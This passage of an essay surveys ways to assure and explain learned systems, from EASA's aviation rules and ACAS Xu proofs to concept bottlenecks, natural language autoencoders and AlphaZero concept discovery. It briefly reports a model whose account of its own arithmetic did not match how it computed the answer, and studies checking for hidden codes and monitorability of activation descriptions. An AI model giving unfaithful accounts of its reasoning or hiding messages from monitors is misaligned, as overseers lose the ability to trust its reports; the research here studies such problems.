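| Requirement | Stop the pump within a second if the pressure exceeds 8 bar | Find the runway in a camera picture from 3 km away in daylight |
| Design | Read the pressure ten times a second and act after two high readings | A 20-layer network and 100,000 labelled pictures |
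| Code | A comparison with 8.0 | A routine that multiplies and adds, plus five million weights |
| Test | The pump stops at 8.1 bar but not at 7.9 | The network finds the runway in 99.5% of 10,000 new pictures |

If the pump's limit changes to 7 bar, an engineer can follow the links to the comparison and the tests that need updating. If a test fails, the engineer can follow the links back to the code responsible. Engineers also check that the tests run all the code, because untested code may do something nobody asked for.

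The runway detector is hard to trace from the requirement onward, because nobody can define a runway as a rule about pixels. The labelled pictures serve as the definition instead. Engineers chose 20 layers because that number worked well, not because anything about daylight required it. They can easily trace the routine that multiplies and adds, but the weights determine the answer, and nobody can say which requirement any one weight implements. Checking that the tests run all the code doesn't help, because a few pictures are enough to run all of it. If the detector misses a runway in fog, the engineers have no faulty line to correct. They add pictures of fog and retrain, which can change all five million weights, so they have to repeat the tests that the old version passed.

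### Evidence about data and training

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that learned behaviour can be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as engineers do for conventional systems. The regulator asks for "learning assurance", which it defined in a March 2024 concept paper. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

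Much of this depends on the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions the model has to handle. For the runway detector, these might include the distance, the angle of approach, the light and the weather. The developer uses the domain to choose the training data, and the finished system has to check that its inputs stay within it. Engineers can then trace a requirement about fog to training pictures taken in fog and to test results on similar pictures, but they still can't trace it to particular weights. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft, reports that the agency calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability.

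Even this replacement has gaps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives little guidance on how to turn requirements for the whole system into requirements for the learned component, and then for the network, while keeping the links between them.

Aviation engineers grade a component from A to E by how much harm its failure could do, with A for catastrophic failures. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or lower. It would accept models trained without labels only at level D.

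The concept paper isn't binding. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. A new draft of the concept paper, open for comments until August 2026, adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that work with little or no human involvement.

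ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for carmakers, deals with cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. A camera system may meet every written requirement and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky, because nobody thought to write a requirement about it. Tracing every requirement to code would not reveal the missing one, so developers following the standard look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about and reduce the risk from those that remain.

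### Explanations for investigators and pilots

EASA's 2024 paper lists 19 objectives for explainability. Nine are for developers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want a detailed view of how the system works. The other ten are for its users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

Suppose a system advises a crew to divert to another airport, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway there. To meet the first nine objectives, the developer has to:

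- identify who needs explanations besides the users, and what for
- document the methods that will provide them
- make the system report how confident it is in its output
- make it monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits
- record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards

Investigators could use the recording to reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and advice, and to see whether communication with the crew had broken down. That may be enough to show that the system used an old weather report. If its inputs were correct, the investigators would have to look inside the model. EASA mentions saliency maps and images that strongly activate a unit as ways to do this, but calls them only illustrative. It also accepts that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough.

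The crew need something much shorter, such as "Thunderstorm over the destination, based on radar at 14:05". EASA wants explanations for users to be clear, unambiguous and relevant enough for them to judge whether the advice is appropriate. The developer should also decide how much detail to give and when, and let users ask for more. EASA also wants users to be trained to respond to the system's warnings about its own limits.

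If a decision is urgent, EASA sees no benefit in explaining it at that moment. The crew have to rely on what they learned in training about how the system behaves, which the agency calls "latent explainability". But if a system is about to lower the landing gear, it should alert the crew first, because this changes how the aircraft flies. EASA's approach to urgent decisions seems more practical than expecting a pilot to study an explanation, although it assumes the system's behavior is regular enough for people to learn.

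One objective, EXP-17, requires the developer to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA doesn't say in that passage what validity means or suggest how to demonstrate it. This is a serious gap if validity means faithfulness, because Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was clear, relevant and on time, but didn't match how it had found the answer.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

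The best-known attempt to check a learned aviation component by mathematical proof concerns ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its engineers modeled how two aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer used the model to fill in a huge table. For each encounter, the table scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

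The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one of five possible previous pieces of advice and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are five measurements: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

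Engineers can trace the table back to a model and penalties they chose. They can also compare a network with every entry in the table, but that doesn't check the encounters that fall between entries. *DeepSafe* (2017) points out that developers test networks on a finite set of inputs, whereas formal verification can cover every possible input.

To see how this works, take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units:

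h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1. A verification program searches for an x that breaks this rule. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. If x is 0, so is y. There is no counterexample, so the rule holds for every value of x. Testing individual values could not prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

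Each unit is either at zero or above it, so two units give up to four cases, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this exponential growth limits such proofs to small networks. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that avoids most of the cases. It first solves the linear equations, temporarily allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then tries to repair each inconsistency, and considers a unit's two cases separately only if the repair fails. The method handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

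The researchers wrote ten properties for the prototype ACAS Xu networks and checked six of them on only one network each. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. They proved this for 42 networks, at high speeds and at distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.

Other checks did not end in a proof. The program ran out of time on one property. For another, it found an encounter in which a network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. A counterexample is useful because it shows engineers exactly which input produces the error, though it does not show which weights cause it.

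The proof about an aircraft straight ahead doesn't cover a distance of 2,000 feet, and ten properties are far from a full description of safe flying. A proof can't show that the sensors are accurate or that the engineers chose sensible costs for the table. It also doesn't explain why a network gives the advice it does, so people can't use it to guess how the network behaves outside the proven range.

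Engineers could write these properties because the inputs and outputs have names, even though the 300 units don't. They could translate "straight ahead and coming closer" into ranges of angles and speeds, but nobody can translate "there is a runway in the picture" into ranges of pixel values. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type often used for images, but engineers would still lack a definition of a runway in pixel values. For images, researchers can more easily prove that tiny changes to a particular picture leave the answer the same. Such a proof protects against some adversarial examples but doesn't show that the original answer was right.

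### Circuits that no engineer would draw

Learning can also break the chain for a component that contains no neural network. In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues described in Nature Communications how they used deep learning to design circuits for high-frequency radio chips. Engineers normally start from a familiar template, such as a coil or a straight line of metal, and adjust its dimensions. Their method allows almost any pattern of metal. A grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or empty, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰.

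Simulating the electromagnetic behaviour of even one circuit layout is slow. The researchers trained a network to predict the result quickly, then had a search program try many layouts and keep those closest to the behaviour they wanted. The method produces a design in minutes. The layouts look almost random, but the circuits the team built worked in tests. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that the layouts can work better than conventional ones, even though people can't really understand them. He warned that the method makes mistakes that human designers have to correct.

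Engineers can inspect every part of such a circuit, and the laws of electromagnetism account for everything it does, but they have no short description of what each part is for. In a conventional circuit, a line might be a quarter of a wavelength long, which at 60 GHz is 1.25 mm, ignoring the effect of the chip's material. To make the circuit work at 50 GHz instead, an engineer knows to lengthen the line to 1.5 mm. If a batch of chips responds at the wrong frequency, she knows to measure that line first. In the random-looking pattern, she doesn't know which squares set the frequency, so she can't adjust it by hand or tell which manufacturing faults would matter most.

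Modification may be the smallest of these losses. If a new design takes minutes, it may be cheaper to run the search again than to understand the old one. Knowing the limits is harder to replace, because a reason also shows where it stops applying. The quarter-wavelength rule warns the engineer that the line will behave differently at 90 GHz. Without a rule, she has to think of each condition and test it, and could easily overlook one. (The transformer that continued ellipses without using forces had a similar weakness.)

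### Can testing and proof replace reasons?

An engineer could reply that a circuit only has to work, and measurements can show whether it does. This is convincing for the radio chips because the network only suggests a layout, which engineers can check with the slow simulation and the finished chip without relying on the network's predictions. EASA accepts similar reasoning for software tools, which may not need their own approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output. But when a learned model completely replaces a physics simulation, EASA wants the model's accuracy to match the simulation's credibility, or the developer to compensate for the difference.

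Traceability doesn't guarantee safety either. In the Boeing 737 MAX, a program that pushed the nose down relied on a single sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes after the sensor gave wrong readings. The main fault was in the design and its assumptions, which tracing requirements to code can't fix. But investigators could identify the reliance on one sensor because the design was readable, and Boeing changed the software to compare two.

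Testing alone is impractical for the most dangerous failures. For large aircraft, regulators want less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence from test flights, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day more than 800 years. Simulation is faster, but engineers have to show that it includes the rare conditions that cause accidents. This is a good reason to keep learned components out of levels A and B for now, though testing within a well-defined domain may be enough for less critical functions.

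Engineers can also put a conventional program around a network, for example to block "clear of conflict" whenever another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They can trace that requirement to a line of code and test it, whatever the network's weights are. This works for rules they can state in terms of the available measurements. A similar program for the runway detector could reject a runway that appears in the wrong place on the map, but it couldn't tell whether a grey strip in the picture is a runway or a road.

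## Can a model's decisions be explained in the user's own vocabulary?

The collision-avoidance measurements already had names, but when a network works from pixels, someone has to supply them. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a symbolic interface in 2021 that would supply names for both the system's explanations and the user's advice to it, without changing how the system computes.

The interface is meant to overcome vocabulary mismatch, where the model's features don't correspond to the user's concepts. Building it requires a list of concepts and a way to detect each one. Users or developers can write the list, or software can extract it from documents about the field. Existing object detectors may be enough for everyday things, because most people agree on what counts as a chair. For specialist terms, an expert has to provide examples of what does and doesn't count. Symbols that a system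 generates for efficiency can't replace these concepts, because they may mean nothing to the user.

People can also use the same concepts to advise a model. The group's EXPAND system uses human feedback to train networks that learn from pixels. A person names the objects that matter for an action, and an object detector finds them in the image, so the person doesn't have to outline them each time.

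### Why not walk through the skull?

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, turned the explanation half of this proposal into an algorithm. One of their examples comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and fetch a key. A user who sees this plan might ask why the character doesn't just keep moving left. The system looks for a missing precondition, which is a fact that has to be true for an action to work:

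1. Users name concepts they think matter, such as being on a ladder or holding the key. A classifier learns to detect each concept from examples, and the system adds each concept's opposite to the list.
2. The system tries the user's plan in its own model of the game until an action fails.
3. It lists every concept that is absent from the state in which the action failed.
4. It samples nearby states and tries the same action there. Whenever the action works, the system strikes out every listed concept that is absent from that state, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
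5. It presents a concept that is still on the list as the missing precondition.

Suppose three concepts are absent when the character walks into the skull, and the system then finds two states in which moving left works:

| Concept | First working state | Second working state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skull on the left | Present | Present | Stays on the list |
| Holding the key | Absent | Absent | Struck out |
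| On the top platform | Present | Absent | Struck out |

The explanation is that moving left failed because there was a skull on the left. If nobody had named the skull, the list would be empty. That would show that the vocabulary was incomplete, and the system could prompt the user for more concepts.

Some plans work but cost too much. In a modified version of the game, the character can attack the skull instead of jumping over it. The system samples states with a skull on the left, tries the attack in each, and reports the lowest cost it finds. It might report, for example, that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. The original plan costs 20 in total, so this is enough to explain why the system chose it. But the true minimum may be lower, because the sample may have missed a state where attacking costs less.

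Strict elimination also depends on very accurate classifiers. Those for *Montezuma's Revenge* averaged 99.72% accuracy. If each one missed its concept in 0.28% of states, the real precondition would have a 0.9972¹⁰⁰, or about 76%, chance of surviving 100 working states. With 90% accuracy, it would almost never survive.

Sreedharan and colleagues therefore replaced strict elimination with probabilities that take classifier errors into account. Without those errors, a simplified version of the calculation is

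confidence = p / (p + (1 − p)qⁿ)

where p is the initial probability that the concept is a precondition, q is the share of all states that contain it, and n is the number of working states sampled, all of which contain it. If p is 0.5 and the concept is present in half of all states, ten working states raise the confidence to 99.9%. If it is present in 99% of states, they raise it only to 52.5%, because an irrelevant concept would probably have been there too. In the experiments, the search found the right concept every time, but its confidence in one very common concept was only 0.511.

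The method can explain any system that allows such sampling, including a neural network or a simulator. It explains why the user's plan would fail or do worse than the system's in the system's model of the task, but not how a network came up with its own plan. A hospital would also need a good simulator of patients, because it can't send hundreds of real patients home to see which ones get worse.

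### Tests on students

Sreedharan and colleagues first tested whether students preferred these explanations to shorter ones that only pointed out the failed action or listed the cost of each step. The students chose the explanation with a precondition in 19 of 20 cases and the one with a cost rule in 16 of 20. They rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5.

A second test measured how well students played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. They had to turn on a switch first, but nobody told them this. If they pushed the box too early, they saw an explanation and had to start again. The 23 students whose explanation stated the missing precondition finished in 44 seconds and 36 steps on average. The 25 who saw a saliency map took 134 seconds and 53 steps, even though every map highlighted the switch.

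This is better evidence than a preference, because the students had to use what they had learned. It also fits the finding by Colin and colleagues that saliency maps show people where to look but not what to look for. But the students were learning a rule of the game, and a sentence that states a rule obviously helps more than a picture that hints at it. The test doesn't show that people can follow a complex decision once someone translates it into their words.

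The conditions were also unusually favourable. All the participants were graduate students, the games were small, and every set of classifiers was more than 99% accurate on average. The researchers chose the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge* themselves, while other students supplied those for Sokoban. In the second test, the researchers collected 60 responses but discarded 12 from players who did not report looking at the explanation. If more of these came from one group than the other, discarding them could have affected the comparison.

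### Finding a concept inside a network

A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations that represents a human concept. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. To find out whether a melanoma classifier uses irregular borders, for example, researchers would collect pictures of moles with irregular borders and random pictures for comparison. They would record the classifier's activations at one layer and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the pictures with irregular borders.

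The researchers then calculate how the melanoma score s would respond if the activations h moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇s(h) · v

The gradient ∇s(h) lists how fast the score rises as each activation rises. Suppose the layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards irregular borders would raise the score. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 of 100 melanoma pictures, the concept scores 0.8 for melanoma.

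The chess probes tested only whether a concept could be read from the activations, while sensitivity also tests whether the output responds to it. A set of random pictures also produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from those of the random sets. This guards against chance results but not badly chosen examples. If most of the pictures with irregular borders also contain surgical ink, the direction will mix the two, and a high score could come from the ink.

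Looking for a single unit instead of a direction seems less promising. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) gave records from a hospital emergency department to TabPFN, a network for data in tables. They tested whether each unit responded specifically to one diagnosis code, such as heart failure, and found a statistically significant match for fewer than 1% of units. Their strict correction for the huge number of comparisons may have hidden some weaker matches, and the network could still represent a diagnosis across many units.

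### Making a network use named concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, have to predict human concepts on the way to an answer:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into a score for each concept. The second part, f, predicts the answer from these scores alone. Training reduces the errors in both the answer and the concept scores, so someone has to label the concepts in the training images.

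Suppose f diagnoses arthritis when this total is above zero:

3 × bone spurs + 2 × narrowed joint − 3

For one patient, g gives bone spurs a score of 0.2 and a narrowed joint 0.9. The total is 0.6 + 1.8 − 3 = −0.6, so the model finds no arthritis. A radiologist who can see bone spurs in the picture changes the first score to 1. The total rises to 1.8, and the model diagnoses arthritis. Correcting a concept's score this way is called an intervention, and it lets an expert contest a decision without retraining the model.

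The radiologist still can't see why g gave bone spurs a score of 0.2. It may have responded to something that often appears with them, and an accurate score doesn't rule this out. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, also object that naming features a network has learned is subjective. They prefer to start from inputs that people already understand, z₁, z₂ and so on, and let a network choose how much weight each one gets for a particular case:

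ŷ = a + π₁(x)z₁ + π₂(x)z₂ + …

A doctor would see exactly how much each of the six pneumonia measurements added to her patient's result, but not why the network assigned those weights. The explanation would be faithful because the model calculates its answer from it, but it could still be useless. One version of the model classified simple shapes accurately even though its weights identified the relevant pixels hardly better than chance.

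### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information unrelated to its name, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a collection of pictures is half crows and half ravens, all with black wings. The label "black wings" is the same for every picture, so it can't help tell the birds apart. But g might score crows 0.9 and ravens 0.8, and f could then separate them perfectly. A user would see a high score for black wings and a correct answer, but wouldn't know how the score led to the answer.

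Interventions can then cause errors. If a user confirms that a raven has black wings by raising the score for "black wings" from 0.8 to 1, the model may classify the bird as a crow.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms of leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here Cᵢ is the true label for a concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the right answer:

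task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

For the crows and ravens, the true label gives no information about the bird, while the score gives one bit, which is enough to decide between two equally likely answers.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" bottlenecks that do this. Other designs, such as concept embedding models, represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score to gain accuracy, but this leaves more room for leakage.

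Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. He trained models to identify bird species from photographs, using only 22 named concepts. A model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. Another model, which had 500 extra numbers in its bottleneck that stood for no named concept, identified 73.3%. Both models detected the 22 concepts about equally well.

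The second model also responded well to interventions, because its training included a penalty for naming the wrong bird when all 22 concepts had their true values. Without this penalty, some leaky models did not improve when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts. He also compared the five largest weights each model used for a species. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two non-leaky models trained from different starting points.

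Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model gives users the same partial explanation and better answers. This is a good argument for someone who mainly wants to correct the model, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know why it chose a species, because the 22 concepts can't account for the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy. He replies that even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions if the list of concepts is incomplete. But an incomplete list makes such a model less accurate, and its answers still follow from the scores the user can see.

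Accuracy doesn't show that the concept names mean anything either. Suppose a network summarises a picture in two numbers, p and q, and its designers call p + q "wings" and p − q "beak". The names are meaningless, but f can add the two scores and halve the result to recover p, then subtract p from the "wings" score to get q. The model can therefore be as accurate as one that uses p and q directly. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows more generally that if a model can separate the classes using d numbers, it can very probably still separate them using random "concepts", once there are about d of them. The paper proposes a tree of smaller decisions with only a few concepts at each branch, which makes it harder for meaningless concepts to pass on all the information.

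Leakage scores should also be interpreted cautiously. A score of zero means the predicted concepts carry no more information than the true ones would. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs but trained each only once.

| Design | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
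| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model seems to have the least leakage only because it predicts the answer from the picture instead of from its concepts. A buyer who chose it for that reason would get a list of concepts that the answer does not depend on.

### Describing activations in English

Concept vectors and bottlenecks both require a list of concepts. A language model can describe activations without one, using any word in its vocabulary. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model had learned to hint at a secret word, "tree", without using it, and the oracle's answer revealed the word. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe features instead.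 For a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

Methods like these learn from examples for which researchers already know the right answer, and nobody has such answers for most of what a model encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. They used two copies of the language model they wanted to study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short description z. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

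‖h − R(z)‖²

The description is already text, so it doesn't need to be labeled afterwards, as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. After training, the reconstructed activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. It isn't clear how much of the rest has no name and how much the verbalizer left out.

This formula doesn't require a description to be readable or true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on summaries of text and later penalised it for drifting too far from that style. They also checked whether the descriptions contained a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

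The descriptions have helped researchers find a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned the foreign language well before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt suggested that language. The researchers guessed that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated answers, and later found such examples.

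Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time.

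Details in these descriptions are often wrong. In a test on a text about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which did not fall with further training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no comparable way to check a claim about what the model was planning.

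*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. Similarly, a hospital number lets a clerk find the right patient's file but doesn't describe the patient's illness.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports them with an experiment that used one system's own reconstructor as the judge. Descriptions of the right activation scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one false claim added or substituted, the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from guessing. The study also treats the original descriptions as true, although some probably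 contained mistakes. It tested a single system and no human readers, but a person would have even less information than the reconstructor, whose output could be compared with the real activation.

The descriptions also may not reveal anything that isn't in the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks they add nothing beyond what the describing model could get from the original input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that this is hard to test because an oracle may use the activation to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from that text.

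Newer results are more encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to work out a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations therefore seem to hold information that doesn't easily show up in the model's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the same test would be less informative for a more capable model.

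Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by having another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones briefly at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the reconstruction task so that the system learns the whole range of activations that could fit a description. This limited the growth of false claims during training.

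But descriptions seem to help little with the contrastive questions that people usually ask. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If an applicant asks whether a higher income would have got her the loan, a counterfactual explanation tested on the model would help her more.

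### When the right word is missing

A user's vocabulary can fit a model badly and still yield a plausible story. Imagine that a hospital's model flags every pneumonia patient who lives in a nursing home and nobody else. The hospital's list of concepts includes "over 65" but not "lives in a nursing home". Its last 1,000 patients were:

| | Over 65 | 65 or younger |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing home (all flagged) | 95 | 5 |
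| Own home (none flagged) | 300 | 600 |

The model flagged 24% of the patients over 65 and fewer than 1% of the others, so age looks like an excellent explanation. Doctors would readily accept it because age is in the CURB-65 score. A concept activation vector for age could score highly, the age score in a bottleneck model could carry information about the nursing home, and a verbalizer could output "elderly patient".

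Sreedharan and colleagues' method is designed to detect missing words, but it could fail here too. Suppose it samples 20 flagged patients to find out what a patient needs in order to be flagged. There is about a one in three chance that all 20 are over 65, which would keep "over 65" on the list. The confidence formula would then give more than 99.9% confidence in the wrong reason, because it assumes that an irrelevant concept is as common among flagged patients as among patients in general. Since 39.5% of all the patients are over 65, 20 older patients in a row would be almost impossible by chance under that assumption. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations built from users' own concepts can easily feed confirmation bias.

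As with the "superheroes" feature, only cases where the two explanations disagree would show which is right, such as an 80-year-old who lives at home or a 50-year-old in a nursing home. Someone satisfied with "over 65" is unlikely to look for them. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that a system never become certain of an interpretation that relies only on concepts it already has, and that it use a saliency map or similar clue to help the user name a missing concept. In this case, highlighting the patient's address might be enough. If people have no word for what the model is using, they would have to learn a new concept.

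## Can people learn the model's concepts instead?

Been Kim, one of the researchers who introduced concept activation vectors, pictures the problem as two overlapping circles, one for the concepts people have and one for the concepts machines have. People and machines share the concepts in the overlap, but each also has concepts the other lacks.

Translating a model's features into existing words works only for concepts that people and the model share. The hospital in the last example could add "lives in a nursing home" to its list because people already had that concept and had just left it out. A concept that only the model has can't be added until someone learns it. The usual example is the program AlphaGo's move 37 in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing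 Vocabulary*, write that nobody yet understands the general idea behind it. They also expect that many concepts that seem to be shared would turn out to differ on closer inspection.

### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search then looks ahead along many lines of play. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack and then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

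They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations. They couldn't find the direction from labelled examples, because nobody knew what to label. Instead, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. If a plan aims at something, the activations should contain more of it along the chosen line. The researchers therefore looked for the vector v whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, while

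v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. This is a convex optimisation problem, a type in which a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is only the best nearby.

Here is an invented case with three units and one step from each of two positions:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
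|---|---|---|---|
| First position | (3, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 1, −1) |
| Second position | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, −1, 1) |

Suppose the chosen line has to score at least 1 point higher each time. (Without some minimum gap, a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality.) The vectors (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0) both meet this requirement, but (1, 0, 0) has a smaller total. The method picks (1, 0, 0), because only the first unit is higher along the chosen line in both positions. One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 units.

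To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They then filtered the results twice.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by testing whether another network could learn them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates.

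The second filter checked for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

"Novel" here means that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters', so a grandmaster may already know such a pattern and avoid it because it looks bad. Schut and colleagues count a combination of familiar concepts as novel if people don't combine them that way.

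### Four world champions

All four players were current or former world champions. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's lines of play for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
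| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would be right for a score of 7 of 16.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes that fit this pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

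The design can't rule out practice effects. A player who has just seen AlphaZero repeatedly reject obvious moves may start to distrust his own first choice, which could raise his score on any set of AlphaZero puzzles. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with champions, who look for surprising moves anyway. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set could still have been easier by chance. A group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions would have helped to show whether either effect raised the scores. The researchers made that comparison for the student network but don't describe one for the players.

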